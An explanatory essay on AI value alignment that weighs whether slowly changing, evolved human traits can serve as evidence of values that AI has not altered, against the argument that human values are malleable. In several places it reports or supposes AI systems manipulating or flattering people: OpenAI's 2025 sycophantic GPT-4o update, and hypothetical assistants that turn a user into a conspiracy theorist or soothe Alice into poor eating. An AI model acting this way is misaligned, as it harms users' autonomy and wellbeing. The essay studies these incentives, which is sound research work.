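# Stable Human Traits as Evidence About Values That AI Has Not Altered

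## Why records of human values are seldom both free of AI influence and up to date

Value alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want and think is right. Nobody has written human values down in full, so developers mostly let their systems infer them from evidence such as people's choices, ratings and writing. Many people now read, write and make decisions with AI systems, so recent evidence may reflect values, or ways of talking about values, that AI has already influenced. Evidence from before the spread of AI avoids this problem, but it may describe values people no longer hold.

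One reply to the dilemma is that some parts of human nature change slowly. If AI cannot alter evolved preferences, basic emotions, the aversion to harming others and widely shared moral intuitions within a few decades, then old records of them are both free of AI influence and still accurate. Critics answer that people's values, and not only their beliefs about how to satisfy them, change over a lifetime and across generations.

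### How AI systems learn values and disturb the evidence

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text, much of it from the public web. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tunes the model on good answers written by humans or existing models, has it write new answers, scores those against a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

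Many of the signals come from people comparing two answers to the same prompt. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) explains that these comparisons are usually turned into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a reward r, and the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The developer finds the rewards that best fit the recorded choices, then trains the AI to earn high reward. Standard versions of the method assume that r does not change over time.

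Recommender systems, which pick the next song or video, rely more on behaviour, inferring preferences from what a person has played, clicked or bought. Economists call these revealed preferences, as opposed to the stated preferences a person gives when asked. A few developers also write values down directly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, and the company trains them on it. AI influences even this method, since several Claude models contributed to the document and Anthropic has Claude use it to construct synthetic training data.

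The people supplying evidence about human values are often using the AI system at the time. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT‑4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. Early tests looked fine, partly because the small number of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout. The clicks recorded what users liked in the moment, which was a poor guide to what they wanted from an assistant.

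*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which the person's preferences change too. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and scores the first exposure at −100. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, after which he scores each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises Bob's scores as he gives them will expose him whenever the interaction runs longer than two steps, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. Tracking his current preferences therefore gives the system an incentive to change them. Serving only his initial preferences would remove that incentive, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, whatever he might otherwise have come to want.

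Across a population, the same process can reinforce itself. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI system that learns from many users and reports an aggregate of their opinions back to them. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains that user's own opinion, and so counts that opinion twice. With N − 1 users, trust λ₁ of the AI in each user and trust λ₂ of each user in the AI, the group settles on a false belief once (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1. For 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough. The model leaves out conversation between users and most fact-checking, so it probably overstates the danger. The paper also reports lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in real users' messages after releases of new GPT versions. This fits the predicted feedback loop, though diversity rose in some cases.

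A thought experiment in Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, shows why old records look attractive. An agent told to pursue the goal somebody put in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what the goal is, whereas an agent told to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. A third instruction is to pursue the goal somebody would have written an hour from now if the agent had never been switched on. That goal is up to date and the agent cannot tamper with it, but nobody can observe it. Relying on stable traits amounts to betting that, for some human values, the first and third instructions give the same goal.

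### Disposition, expression and record

*Contamination* is the influence of AI systems on the values people hold, on how they express them, or on the records from which others learn those values. It can enter at the disposition, the expression or the record. A *disposition* is an underlying tendency to feel, want or judge in certain ways. An *expression* is the behaviour, preference or stated opinion that a disposition produces in a given environment. A *record* is whatever survives of an expression, such as a survey answer, a web page or a log of clicks.

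Contamination of the record is the easiest to measure. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for AI detectors' errors. They estimate that the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. It is 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, so choosing sources carefully reduces the contamination of recent text but does not remove it.

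Survey evidence is more contested. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a privacy survey with 250 paid participants and looked for signs, such as pasted text, that people had used an LLM for at least one open-ended answer. Suspected use ranged from under 10% on the recruitment platform Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A study funded by Prolific, covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the Prolific study mainly looked for chatbots that fill in whole surveys, which Xu and Malkin did not find either, while Xu and Malkin counted people suspected of getting help with an answer. Outside researchers cannot check Prolific's detector, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm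 their suspicions with certainty. Both studies found much higher rates on Mechanical Turk, so the choice of platform matters a great deal.

Preference data may record an AI's judgments instead of a person's, because developers now often have a model judge which of two answers is better. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines the resulting bias as any difference between the probability that the AI judge picks an answer and the probability that a human would.

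AI influence on how people express their values is harder to detect. A person whose wants have not changed may still choose differently when an AI system ranks the options, or may phrase an opinion in words picked up from a chatbot. Xu and Malkin cite research by Yakura and colleagues finding that people had become more likely to use words that LLMs favour, such as "delve". Even if a researcher confirmed that a human typed every word of such a record, it could still contain AI influence.

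AI's influence is deepest when it changes the disposition itself, because then even an honest answer given in person, without a computer, reflects AI. AI can do this by changing behaviour. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress that preferences shape behaviour but that behaviour also creates new preferences, so a habit started by a recommender system can become a taste. Experiments have measured AI influence on people's opinions, but an opinion about policy is very different from a basic emotion or a horror of cruelty.

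The appeal to stable traits is a claim about people's dispositions, and it could be right even if recent surveys and web text are unreliable. Its defenders therefore need old records as well. But an old record shows how a disposition was expressed in an old environment, and the same disposition may lead people to want different things now.

### How old can the evidence be?

A *clean window* is a period whose records predate any appreciable AI influence. Based on the figures above, the clean window for web text ended in about 2022. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) similarly reports a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in studies from after 2022 than in earlier ones. If recommender systems count as AI, the window ended sooner, since personalised feeds were shaping what people watched and bought well before chatbots.

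Old records are prone to *staleness*, the error that arises when a record describes values that have since changed. Its size depends on *drift*, the change over time in the trait or moral view under study, measured here in standard deviations per year. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people differ, so a drift of 0.03 moves the average person by 3% of that spread each year.) Engineers usually correct for staleness by giving old data less weight. Son and colleagues multiply the weight of each comparison by a discount factor for every step into the past. With a factor of 0.9 a year, a comparison fifteen years older than another counts for about a fifth as much. This is sensible when drift is the only problem, but when AI influence is also growing, it gives the most weight to the years that AI has influenced most.

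A small model makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose researchers want the present average of some trait whose variance across people is 1. They have a survey of m people a year from a clean window that lasted w years and ended g years ago, and the average drifts steadily in one direction by d a year. The typical answer is then g + w/2 years old, so the old average misses the present one by

bias = d(g + w/2).

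Chance variation in who answered adds a sampling error of

1/√(mw).

This example pools surveys of 1,000 respondents a year over a ten-year window, with a gap of ten years between the window and the present. In 2026, the window runs from 2006 to 2016. Its 10,000 answers have a sampling error of 0.01 and are 15 years old on average. The table compares this window with a survey of 1,000 people today. That survey has a sampling error of 0.032, and AI may have shifted its answers. Total error is the square root of bias squared plus sampling error squared. All the numbers, including the drift rates, are illustrative.

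| Drift per year (d) | Bias of the old window | Total error of the old window | AI-caused shift beyond which today's survey is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.45 | about 0.45 |
| 0.005 | 0.075 | 0.076 | about 0.07 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0075 | 0.0125 | none needed |

At the fastest drift, the old surveys are nearly useless, because researchers do better with them only if AI has moved people's answers by at least almost half a standard deviation. At the slowest drift, the error from the surveys' age is smaller than the sampling error. Researchers then do better with the old surveys than with today's even if AI has had no effect, because the old surveys together contain ten times as many answers. The conflict between data that is free of AI influence and data that is current nearly disappears. This is the reply's whole appeal, and its defenders have biological grounds to expect drift that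 slow for some inherited traits.

Learning theory has a general version of this result. Researchers including Peter Bartlett studied learning from drifting data in the early 1990s, and *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) summarises the results. If a learner uses the latest r observations, its statistical error shrinks like √(ν/r), where ν measures the complexity of what is being learned, and its drift error grows like rΔ, where Δ bounds the change per step. The best r is proportional to (Δ²/ν)^(−1/3), so it increases as drift slows. The same is true of the survey model, where the sum of bias and sampling error is smallest with a window of (md²)^(−1/3) years. That is about one year at a drift of 0.03 and about sixteen at 0.0005.

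Drift is just as central in models of people who live alongside AI assistants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people adapting to social conditions that move at speed v. Each person's assistant updates its picture of that person at a rate λ while pulling the person towards the picture it already has. In the long run, the picture trails the person by v/λ, however strong the pull, but a stronger pull leaves the person further behind the changing conditions. Both lags are proportional to v, so they disappear when conditions don't change.

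None of this establishes that any human value drifts slowly. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm works without knowing the drift, because it keeps doubling the window for as long as the longer and shorter windows give similar estimates. But it needs trustworthy data up to the present, and there are none after the clean window ends. A difference between an old survey and a new one could be drift, contamination or both. The case for slow drift across the gap therefore has to rest on something else, such as long runs of records from before AI or knowledge of how the trait arises. Steady drift is also an assumption, since a sudden change in moral outlook during the gap would not show up in the window's data.

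So the two sides can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about nearly all of its inputs. They dispute how fast inherited traits can change, and whether preferences, emotions and moral rules are as widely shared and as stable as the reply requires. They also dispute how quickly moral views change and why, and whether media and AI can change what people want within years. Even if some part of human values is stable, they disagree about how much an AI system could learn from that part alone.

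## The case for learning from evolved and widely shared traits

The appeal to stable traits does not require all human values to stand still, only a part that matters enough to be worth learning. In its strongest form, the argument has five steps:

1. People inherit some of their dispositions, and nearly everyone has them.
2. These dispositions change only over many generations.
3. AI will influence people over decades, and through their surroundings rather than their genes.
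4. Evidence about these dispositions from before AI therefore remains accurate.
5. These dispositions account for much of what people care about.

If all of this holds, an AI system can learn much of what people care about from evidence that AI has not influenced.

The argument relies on inherited traits evolving much more slowly than AI can alter values. Suppose, for illustration, that natural selection moves the average of some inherited trait by one standard deviation in 200 generations. At 25 years a generation, that is 5,000 years, or 0.0002 standard deviations a year. A fifteen-year-old record would then be off by 0.003 standard deviations, less than a third of the sampling error in the pooled surveys described above. The difference in speed would shrink if genetic engineering made inherited dispositions alterable too.

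The five steps include no method for separating a lasting disposition from its expression in an old record. A parent's letter from 1950 about dreading polio is good evidence that parents fear for their children, but poor evidence of what parents fear now.

### Old records and new evidence

The argument supports two research strategies. One is to trust old records of the stable dispositions. The other is to gather new evidence where AI has little influence, such as from infants, bodily responses like heart rate, or societies with little internet access.

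Old records describe people today accurately only if the dispositions have barely changed since. New evidence from infants and remote villagers is up to date, but these groups are unlike most of the people an AI system will serve, so the findings apply more widely only if the dispositions are widely shared. If the villagers' average differs from everyone else's by half a standard deviation, an estimate based on them will be wrong by that much, however many villagers take part.

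AI may also have some influence even where its reach is small. Infants do not use chatbots, but they learn from parents who may. Heart rate is hard to fake, but it rises with both delight and fear, so it is weak evidence of what a person values.

Using the strategies together can help separate drift from contamination, which comparing old and new surveys of a single population cannot do. Suppose that answers in a country full of AI users have moved by 0.12 standard deviations since an old survey, while answers in a remote society have moved by 0.02. If both populations would otherwise have drifted equally, AI accounts for the remaining 0.10. That condition is hard to meet because places that AI has not reached usually also differ in schooling, income and media, and the 0.10 would include the effects of those differences.

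### Why complex traits should be nearly universal

Evolutionary theory offers a defence of the claim that nearly everyone shares certain dispositions. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) try to reconcile a universal human nature with each person's genetic uniqueness. They distinguish innate psychology from manifest psychology, much as geneticists distinguish genes from visible traits. People and cultures differ widely in manifest psychology, but they think much of this variety comes from a single innate psychology responding to different circumstances. This distinction resembles the one between disposition and expression.

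They argue that the parts of a complex mechanism depend on one another, so each must have properties that the others can rely on. A car engine still runs with a slightly better or worse part, but a radically different part will stop it unless an engineer redesigns the others to match. Mutation is random and almost never produces many matching changes at once. Sexual reproduction also shuffles the genes of two parents. If a complex mechanism needed many genes that only some people carried, a working set that came together in one person would break up in that person's children. Such a mechanism can last only if nearly everyone carries the genes for all its parts.

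In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried by 10% of the population. If people inherit the genes independently, the chance of having all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so the adaptation appears too rarely for natural selection to favour it much. In general, the chance is pⁿ for n genes that each have frequency p. For six genes, it is 53% if each has a frequency of 90%, and 94% if each has a frequency of 99%. For fifty genes at 99%, it is only about 60%. The more complex the mechanism, the closer to universal its genes must be for it to work in most people.

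Yudkowsky also argues that the genes behind such mechanisms tend to spread one after another, because a gene that is useful only alongside another gains little until the other is common. Later genes that depend on an early one tend to lock it in place, because a change that would improve the early gene on its own may stop the later ones from working. For example, some genes that control human embryonic development have recognisable counterparts in fruit flies. Where two variants of a gene do compete, he expects one to win in a few hundred generations. His account gives reason to expect such traits to change slowly as well as to be widely shared, though he gives no measurements of how fast any human emotion or preference has evolved.

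Heritability is the share of the differences between people that genetic differences explain. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, so the number of legs has a heritability of about zero, although genes plainly specify it. Tooby and Cosmides therefore regard high heritability as a sign that a trait is probably not a complex adaptation. In their hypothetical example, everyone has the same mechanism for regulating aggression, but genetic differences affect how easily the mechanism switches on. How easily people are provoked would then be heritable, but the mechanism itself would not be, because everyone has it.

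The argument gives good reason to expect the same mechanisms in everyone, but it allows their strength to vary from person to person. This is a serious limit for an AI system trying to learn values. Most real choices set one concern against another, so the system must know how strongly people feel as well as what they feel.

It also has exceptions. Males and females have different designs, and Tooby and Cosmides accept that selection can preserve several variants when each does better the rarer it is. Models of social behaviour show that cooperators and cheats can coexist in this way. A single gene could, in principle, switch a person from one strategy to another. Yudkowsky allows only the difference between the sexes, and a reader of his essay objected that his account of how genes spread is too strict. The reader pointed out that if a fifth of the population carries gene A, a gene B that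 helps only alongside A can still spread, as long as it does no harm without A. Its average advantage is a fifth of what it would be if everyone carried A, but that may be enough. If something then holds A at 20%, B can become universal while the trait that needs both appears in only one person in five. So almost everyone may carry most of the genes for a complex trait, even if many of them don't show it.

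The argument is stronger across populations. According to genetic studies cited by Tooby and Cosmides, about 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups, 8% between tribes or nations of the same "race", and 7% between "races". Tooby and Cosmides attribute this pattern to parasites, which adapt to the proteins most common among their hosts, so people who differ biochemically from their neighbours have an advantage. They compare the result to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. The material matters a great deal to termites but doesn't change the layout for the people inside. This supports the hope that studying a remote society can teach us about everyone, at least for dispositions that depend little on upbringing.

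None of this shows which human feelings are complex adaptations. Some traits are by-products, like the whiteness of bones, which selection favoured for their rigidity. An aversion to harm or a sense of fairness might be an adaptation with a universal design, a by-product of something else, or largely a product of teaching. Tooby and Cosmides would look for evidence of special design, meaning parts that fit together to solve a particular problem our ancestors faced. Yudkowsky instead cites anthropology, asserting that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise and show them with the same facial expressions. If that is right, it supports the argument for those emotions, but the claim depends on cross-cultural evidence and does not follow from the genetics.

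### From shared emotions to human values

A universal disposition is of little use to an AI system if it has little to do with what people value. The nearest published attempt to connect such dispositions to human values is *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016), an AI safety paper. It informally divides human values into three components: values that humans share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. Its account of the mammalian component comes from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems common to mammals.

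| System | What it drives |
|---|---|
| Seeking | Exploration and the search for food or safety; it also enables the other systems |
| Rage | Attacks on a specific threat |
| Fear | Freezing, often followed by flight or attack |
| Lust | Courtship and reproduction |
| Care | Tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones |
| Panic/grief | Distress at separation, which pushes animals back towards company |
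| Play | Light-hearted behaviour through which young animals bond and learn skills |

Panksepp and Biven locate these systems mainly in regions deep below the cortex, the outer part of the brain. Panksepp adds that living species differ less in these deeper regions than in their higher cortical abilities. If mammals inherited the systems from a common ancestor, the systems have lasted for many millions of years, and a few decades of AI would be very short by comparison. But old systems can respond to new things, as they may when a person panics at losing a phone.

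Sarma and Hay propose these systems as a starting point for an AI that infers people's values from their behavior, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. Such an AI has to begin with a rough idea of what people value. The better that idea is, the fewer examples the AI needs and the fewer harmful mistakes it makes while learning. In one of their examples, a household robot correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious but fails to notice that the family loves it. A robot that started out expecting people to feel attachment and grief would be more likely to notice. It would still have to learn which animals the family loves and which they eat, and Sarma and Hay note that on a farm the same animal may be both loved and eaten.

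Sarma and Hay are explicit that mammalian values are only part of human values, but they suggest that the shared part may be larger than everyday disagreements make it look. For example, if one friend asks for Indian food because she wants something spicy, and another asks for Italian because he wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit both. Sarma and Hay raise the possibility that many conflicts between cultures are of this kind, with different demands resting on values that can be reconciled. If so, a learner that understood the shared emotions would know a good deal about what people care about. The restaurant example shows that such conflicts exist, but not how common they are. Two groups that both want sole control of the same holy place may understand each other perfectly and still find no arrangement that satisfies both.

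The proposal also gives less protection from contamination than it first appears to, because the system keeps learning. Sarma and Hay imagine a system that starts with mammalian values and then studies the world's literature, films and online news to refine its picture of people. AI is now influencing the online material. In the simplest statistical model, a starting assumption counts as a fixed number of observations, and later data gradually outweigh it. Suppose the assumption is worth 1,000 observations, and AI has shifted all later ones by the same amount. After 9,000 of them, the system's estimate includes 90% of the shift. To limit this effect, the system would have to hold its view of stable traits fixed or discount recent evidence against it. Sarma and Hay do not call for either. They expect the cultural component to change and suggest that some historical values may no longer serve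 a purpose once AI has solved problems such as food or energy supply.

They also suggest, in a side remark that is more useful here, applying inverse reinforcement learning to large collections of video and comparing the goals inferred from human behaviour with those inferred from the behaviour of other mammals. They wanted to test the idea of mammalian values, but genuine footage of wild animals could also help to check claims about the emotions humans share with them, because wild animals are about as far from AI influence as any living source of evidence can be. The footage could provide no evidence about values that only humans have.

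*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, goes further and defines human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. Some of these are simple tastes, such as a liking for flowers or for temperatures around 75°F. Others serve the interests of a person and their relatives, and still others, such as a sense of fairness, help groups cooperate. The essay proposes this definition for AI systems that are supposed to learn human values, as an alternative to Yudkowsky's long-standing "coherent extrapolated volition". That is roughly what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The essay objects that nobody can be sure this process settles on a single answer.

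The definition can also include *conditional dispositions*, inherited tendencies whose expression depends on circumstances. In the discussion under the essay, its author gives the hypothetical example that people who grew up when their society was in danger might put more weight on social cohesion. If that tendency turned out to be an adaptation, the conditional tendency itself would count as a human value. This makes the definition more realistic but complicates the use of old records, because a researcher would have to know how dangerous the world seemed to the people who left them and how dangerous it seems to people now.

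The essay acknowledges that the definition gives only a partial ordering of outcomes, because evolved moral intuitions rank some outcomes clearly, such as the killing of all humans, and leave many others unranked. It also concedes that evolutionary psychology is immature and that many of its hypotheses are easier to propose than to test. Where an inherited taste now harms people, as a love of sugar can, the essay relies on something like extrapolated volition, since people also want to live long lives and often welcome help in resisting their appetites.

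If human values are defined as evolved adaptations, then by definition inherited dispositions account for what people care about. Someone whose deepest commitment is to a religion or to the abolition of borders has little reason to accept that definition. A reader of the essay raised a different objection, that ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe are also part of human nature, while concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. An AI system could learn about tribal loyalty from accurate old records and would still have to find out whether people want it to act on that loyalty.

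None of these writers set out to solve the contamination problem, so some steps of the argument have much better support than others. Tooby and Cosmides and Yudkowsky argue that the traits are widely shared, and Sarma and Hay argue that shared emotions underlie much of what people value. They say far less about whether the traits change slowly, and they leave open whether records from before AI stay accurate. Tooby and Cosmides also give a reason for caution when they argue that genes and environment produce every trait together, so a large enough change in either will change the result. They add that evolution has determined which features of the environment matter. For example, diet can make a female ant a worker or a queen, but guitar music has no effect on her growth. Whether AI can alter the expression of an inherited disposition therefore depends on whether it supplies the kind of input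 that disposition responds to. Chatbots now supply attention and approval, and human social emotions respond strongly to both.

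## The case that human values are too changeable for this

Critics of the appeal to stable traits think it rests on a wrong picture of what values are. In their view, people acquire values, revise them and sometimes give them up, so even a perfectly preserved record only shows where somebody had got to at the time. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract by the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann, gives the argument in three premises:

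1. Human values are malleable, not fixed.
2. Some changes in values are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems have a growing capacity to affect how people's values change.

She concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Learning from old records helps AI systems avoid corrupting people's values, but it makes the systems more likely to prevent legitimate changes.

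Ammann calls the first premise *value malleability*. *Legitimate value change* happens through a process the person could endorse, such as reflection or new experience, rather than through manipulation. Legitimacy depends on how the value changed, not on what the new value is. For example, two people may come to the same faith, one legitimately through years of reading and argument, the other through manipulation during weeks without sleep in a cult's compound.

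### How values change over a life

Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, describes three forms of value change. A new value can replace an old one, as when Anna stops eating meat because she has changed her mind about the moral standing of animals. A person can gain a value, as when Bob, who has always valued courage, comes to value compassion as well. A person can also come to understand a value differently, as when Clara, who used to think honesty meant not saying false things, decides it also rules out misleading people with true ones. Ammann counts a change as genuine only if it shows in how the person reasons and acts, and if it could have gone another way.

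The requirement that a person's values could have developed differently answers the objection that children already hold their adult values in latent form and simply grow into them. Ammann imagines a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. If either outcome was possible, the early feeling did not determine the later value.

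Ammann's main argument starts from the limits of human minds. Nobody is born knowing every situation life may bring, so people keep meeting situations on which they have no view, and forming a view means acquiring a new value. Technology creates many of these situations. Her examples include contraception, which changed attitudes to sex, marriage and the role of women, and artificial wombs, which may one day change attitudes to parenthood. Old records lack people's views on newer situations, since no interviewer in 1950 asked how people would feel about a chatbot that imitates a dead parent.

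She also draws on the philosophers L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard. Paul writes about transformative experiences, such as having a child or nearly dying, which change people's values in ways they cannot fully foresee. Callard writes about aspiration, in which people work towards a value they only half grasp, as when somebody keeps going to fine restaurants hoping to learn to appreciate the food. Most people go through at least one transformative experience, and few try to avoid them all.

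These experiences are a bigger problem for records of individuals than for records of populations. Suppose that having a child raises the weight people put on safety by half a standard deviation. If 60% of adults were parents fifteen years ago and 60% are now, the average has not changed, even though many people have. If the share has fallen to 50%, the average has dropped by 0.05 standard deviations, or about 0.003 a year. A record of a woman made ten years ago, before she had children, may be useless to an assistant that serves her now, while a survey of mothers from that time still describes mothers well. A new technology, by contrast, can move the average because it can reach nearly everyone at once.

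### Preferences that depend on the question and on the options

Psychologists have a more radical doubt, which is that many preferences may not exist until somebody asks about them. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews the evidence, including an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. A typical pair of bets looked like this, with each chip worth 25 cents:

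| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

The gamblers split about evenly when they had to choose between the bets. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the long shot, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Slovic argues that because a price is an amount of money, people setting one start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds. Such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with better incentives and tighter controls, but they found the reversals too. When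 three other economists raised the payoffs, a substantial proportion of reversals remained.

A developer who learned from the gamblers' choices would therefore infer different tastes than one who learned from their prices. This makes any record hard to interpret, but it doesn't make old records worse than new ones. If people are inconsistent in the same way today, the casino results still apply. Slovic also reports that reversals disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so people can settle on consistent preferences under some conditions. Much of this case depends on what "constructed" means. *Values and preferences*, a review article, points out that if it only means sensitive to context, then all preferences are constructed, because context influences nearly every part of a choice.

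People also learn to want what they can get. The political theorist Jon Elster examined this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster contrasted this unnoticed adjustment with deliberately training oneself to want less. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and obedience. A woman who told an interviewer in 1950 that she did not want a career may have been sincere. Her answer predates AI, but it may reflect the jobs open to her more than what she would have wanted with a free choice. When millions of people gain new options at once, such answers can change across a whole population.

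### Alice and her assistant

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of changing preferences. In the usual model of an AI system's decisions, the system's actions change the state of the world, s, and one reward function scores the results. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects the person's evaluations. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so two versions of the same person may score the same event differently. An action can change θ as well as s. If no course of action is best according to every version the person could become, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which version's scores count.

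In their leading example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she eats badly but is truly content. The earlier Alice might have been horrified and called this manipulation.

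Some invented numbers show how much depends on which Alice does the scoring. Say the original Alice gives each month of encouragement 5 points and each month of soothing −10. After one month of soothing she becomes a different Alice, who gives encouragement −5 and soothing 10. Over a year, the totals are:

| Whose scores count | Encouragement all year | Soothing all year |
|---|---|---|
| Alice as she was at the start | 60 | −120 |
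| Alice as she is each month | 60 | 100 |
| Alice as she is at the end | 60 | 120 |

Only the original Alice's scores favour encouragement. Carroll and colleagues also consider a rule that lets the assistant act only in ways that every version of the person prefers to having no assistant. If having no assistant scores zero, this rule forbids both soothing, which the original Alice dislikes, and encouragement, which the later Alice dislikes, so the assistant can do nothing. The researchers compare eight rules and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

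The same mathematics can describe cases where the later self seems to have the better claim, though it would be natural to side with the original Alice. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once it does, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges. Her case has the same formal structure as that of Bob, whom an AI system turns into a conspiracy theorist. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, but many would want Diana's trainer to nudge her. A developer cannot distinguish the two cases using scores from before and after the change, and so needs to know what kind of change it was.

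### When a clean record is out of date for good reasons

Training on old records favors Alice's original values over her later ones. That is right if the assistant manipulated her, but it overrules her if she changed her mind after long reflection. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them when it learned his preferences.

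*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes learning about one's wants from a change in values. Learning is easy for an assistant to handle. If Alice orders fast food because her doctor has told her that she has recovered, she still values her health, and an assistant could reach the right answer by combining her old values with the new facts. But suppose she has come to care less about living a long time and more about dinners with friends. Her new preferences are no better informed than her old ones, so more information cannot show which to follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the assistant should instead meet a standard of good assistance, which includes letting a person's values grow without manipulating them.

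Contamination covers all AI influence, good or bad, so it includes legitimate changes in people's values. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for the best arguments about eating meat, think them over for months and become a vegetarian. That change is legitimate, but a record from before AI leaves it out. Suppose the average answer to some moral question has moved by 0.3 standard deviations since an old survey, 0.2 through argument and experience and 0.1 through manipulation. The old survey is then 0.2 away from what people would think without the manipulation, while today's survey is only 0.1 away. In practice, nobody can directly observe how much of the change came from each cause.

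Researchers made a more forceful case against freezing values in 2026. Kanwal and Tran want developers to stop treating preferences as a fixed target and to govern how AI systems influence the way preferences develop, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection. Tomašev and colleagues, whose model of people and their assistants appeared earlier, warn of "value lock-in", in which assistants tie people to their past values while social conditions move on. A frozen record is an extreme case, in which the assistant never updates its picture of the person. In their equations, the person's values then move at only w/(α + w) of the speed of social conditions, where w is how strongly the person adapts to those conditions and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person back. With the paper's default settings, w = 0.05 and α = 0.1, that fraction is one third, and the person keeps falling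 further behind, whereas without an assistant they would trail by a constant distance.

The model contains no data on real people, and it assumes that social conditions determine a best set of values, so values that lag behind those conditions always count as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. They also let every dimension of value drift, including forty meant to represent values common to all cultures, though defenders of stable traits deny that such values drift. When conditions hardly change, strong anchoring produces a much smaller loss in the same model.

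### The defender's answer

A defender can accept nearly all of these examples and reply that they concern particular wants and opinions. Alice changed her mind about food, and the gamblers contradicted themselves about bets, but none of them lost the capacity for fear or acquired a new basic emotion. Having a child may feel like becoming a different person, but if Panksepp is right that mammals inherit an emotional system for looking after their young, the baby has activated a disposition the parent already had. Contraception changed the consequences of sex, and attitudes followed, perhaps without any change in desire, jealousy or love of children.

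Ammann discusses a similar objection. Garry comes to love poetry, and a sceptic says that he has always valued pleasure and has merely found a new source of it. She replies that this explanation is empty, because anyone can explain away any change by supposing a deeper value behind it. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure does not help to predict whether he will like jazz. Her reply is good against a vague appeal to pleasure but weaker against inherited dispositions, because researchers can look for those separately, in infants, other mammals and distant societies, and may fail to find them. Ammann also allows that evolution may have hardwired some values, such as not wanting to be hungry, and that these are less likely to change. Kanwal and Tran describe abstract values such as security and benevolence as relatively persistent, though they cite research in which a society's values shift as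 new generations replace old ones.

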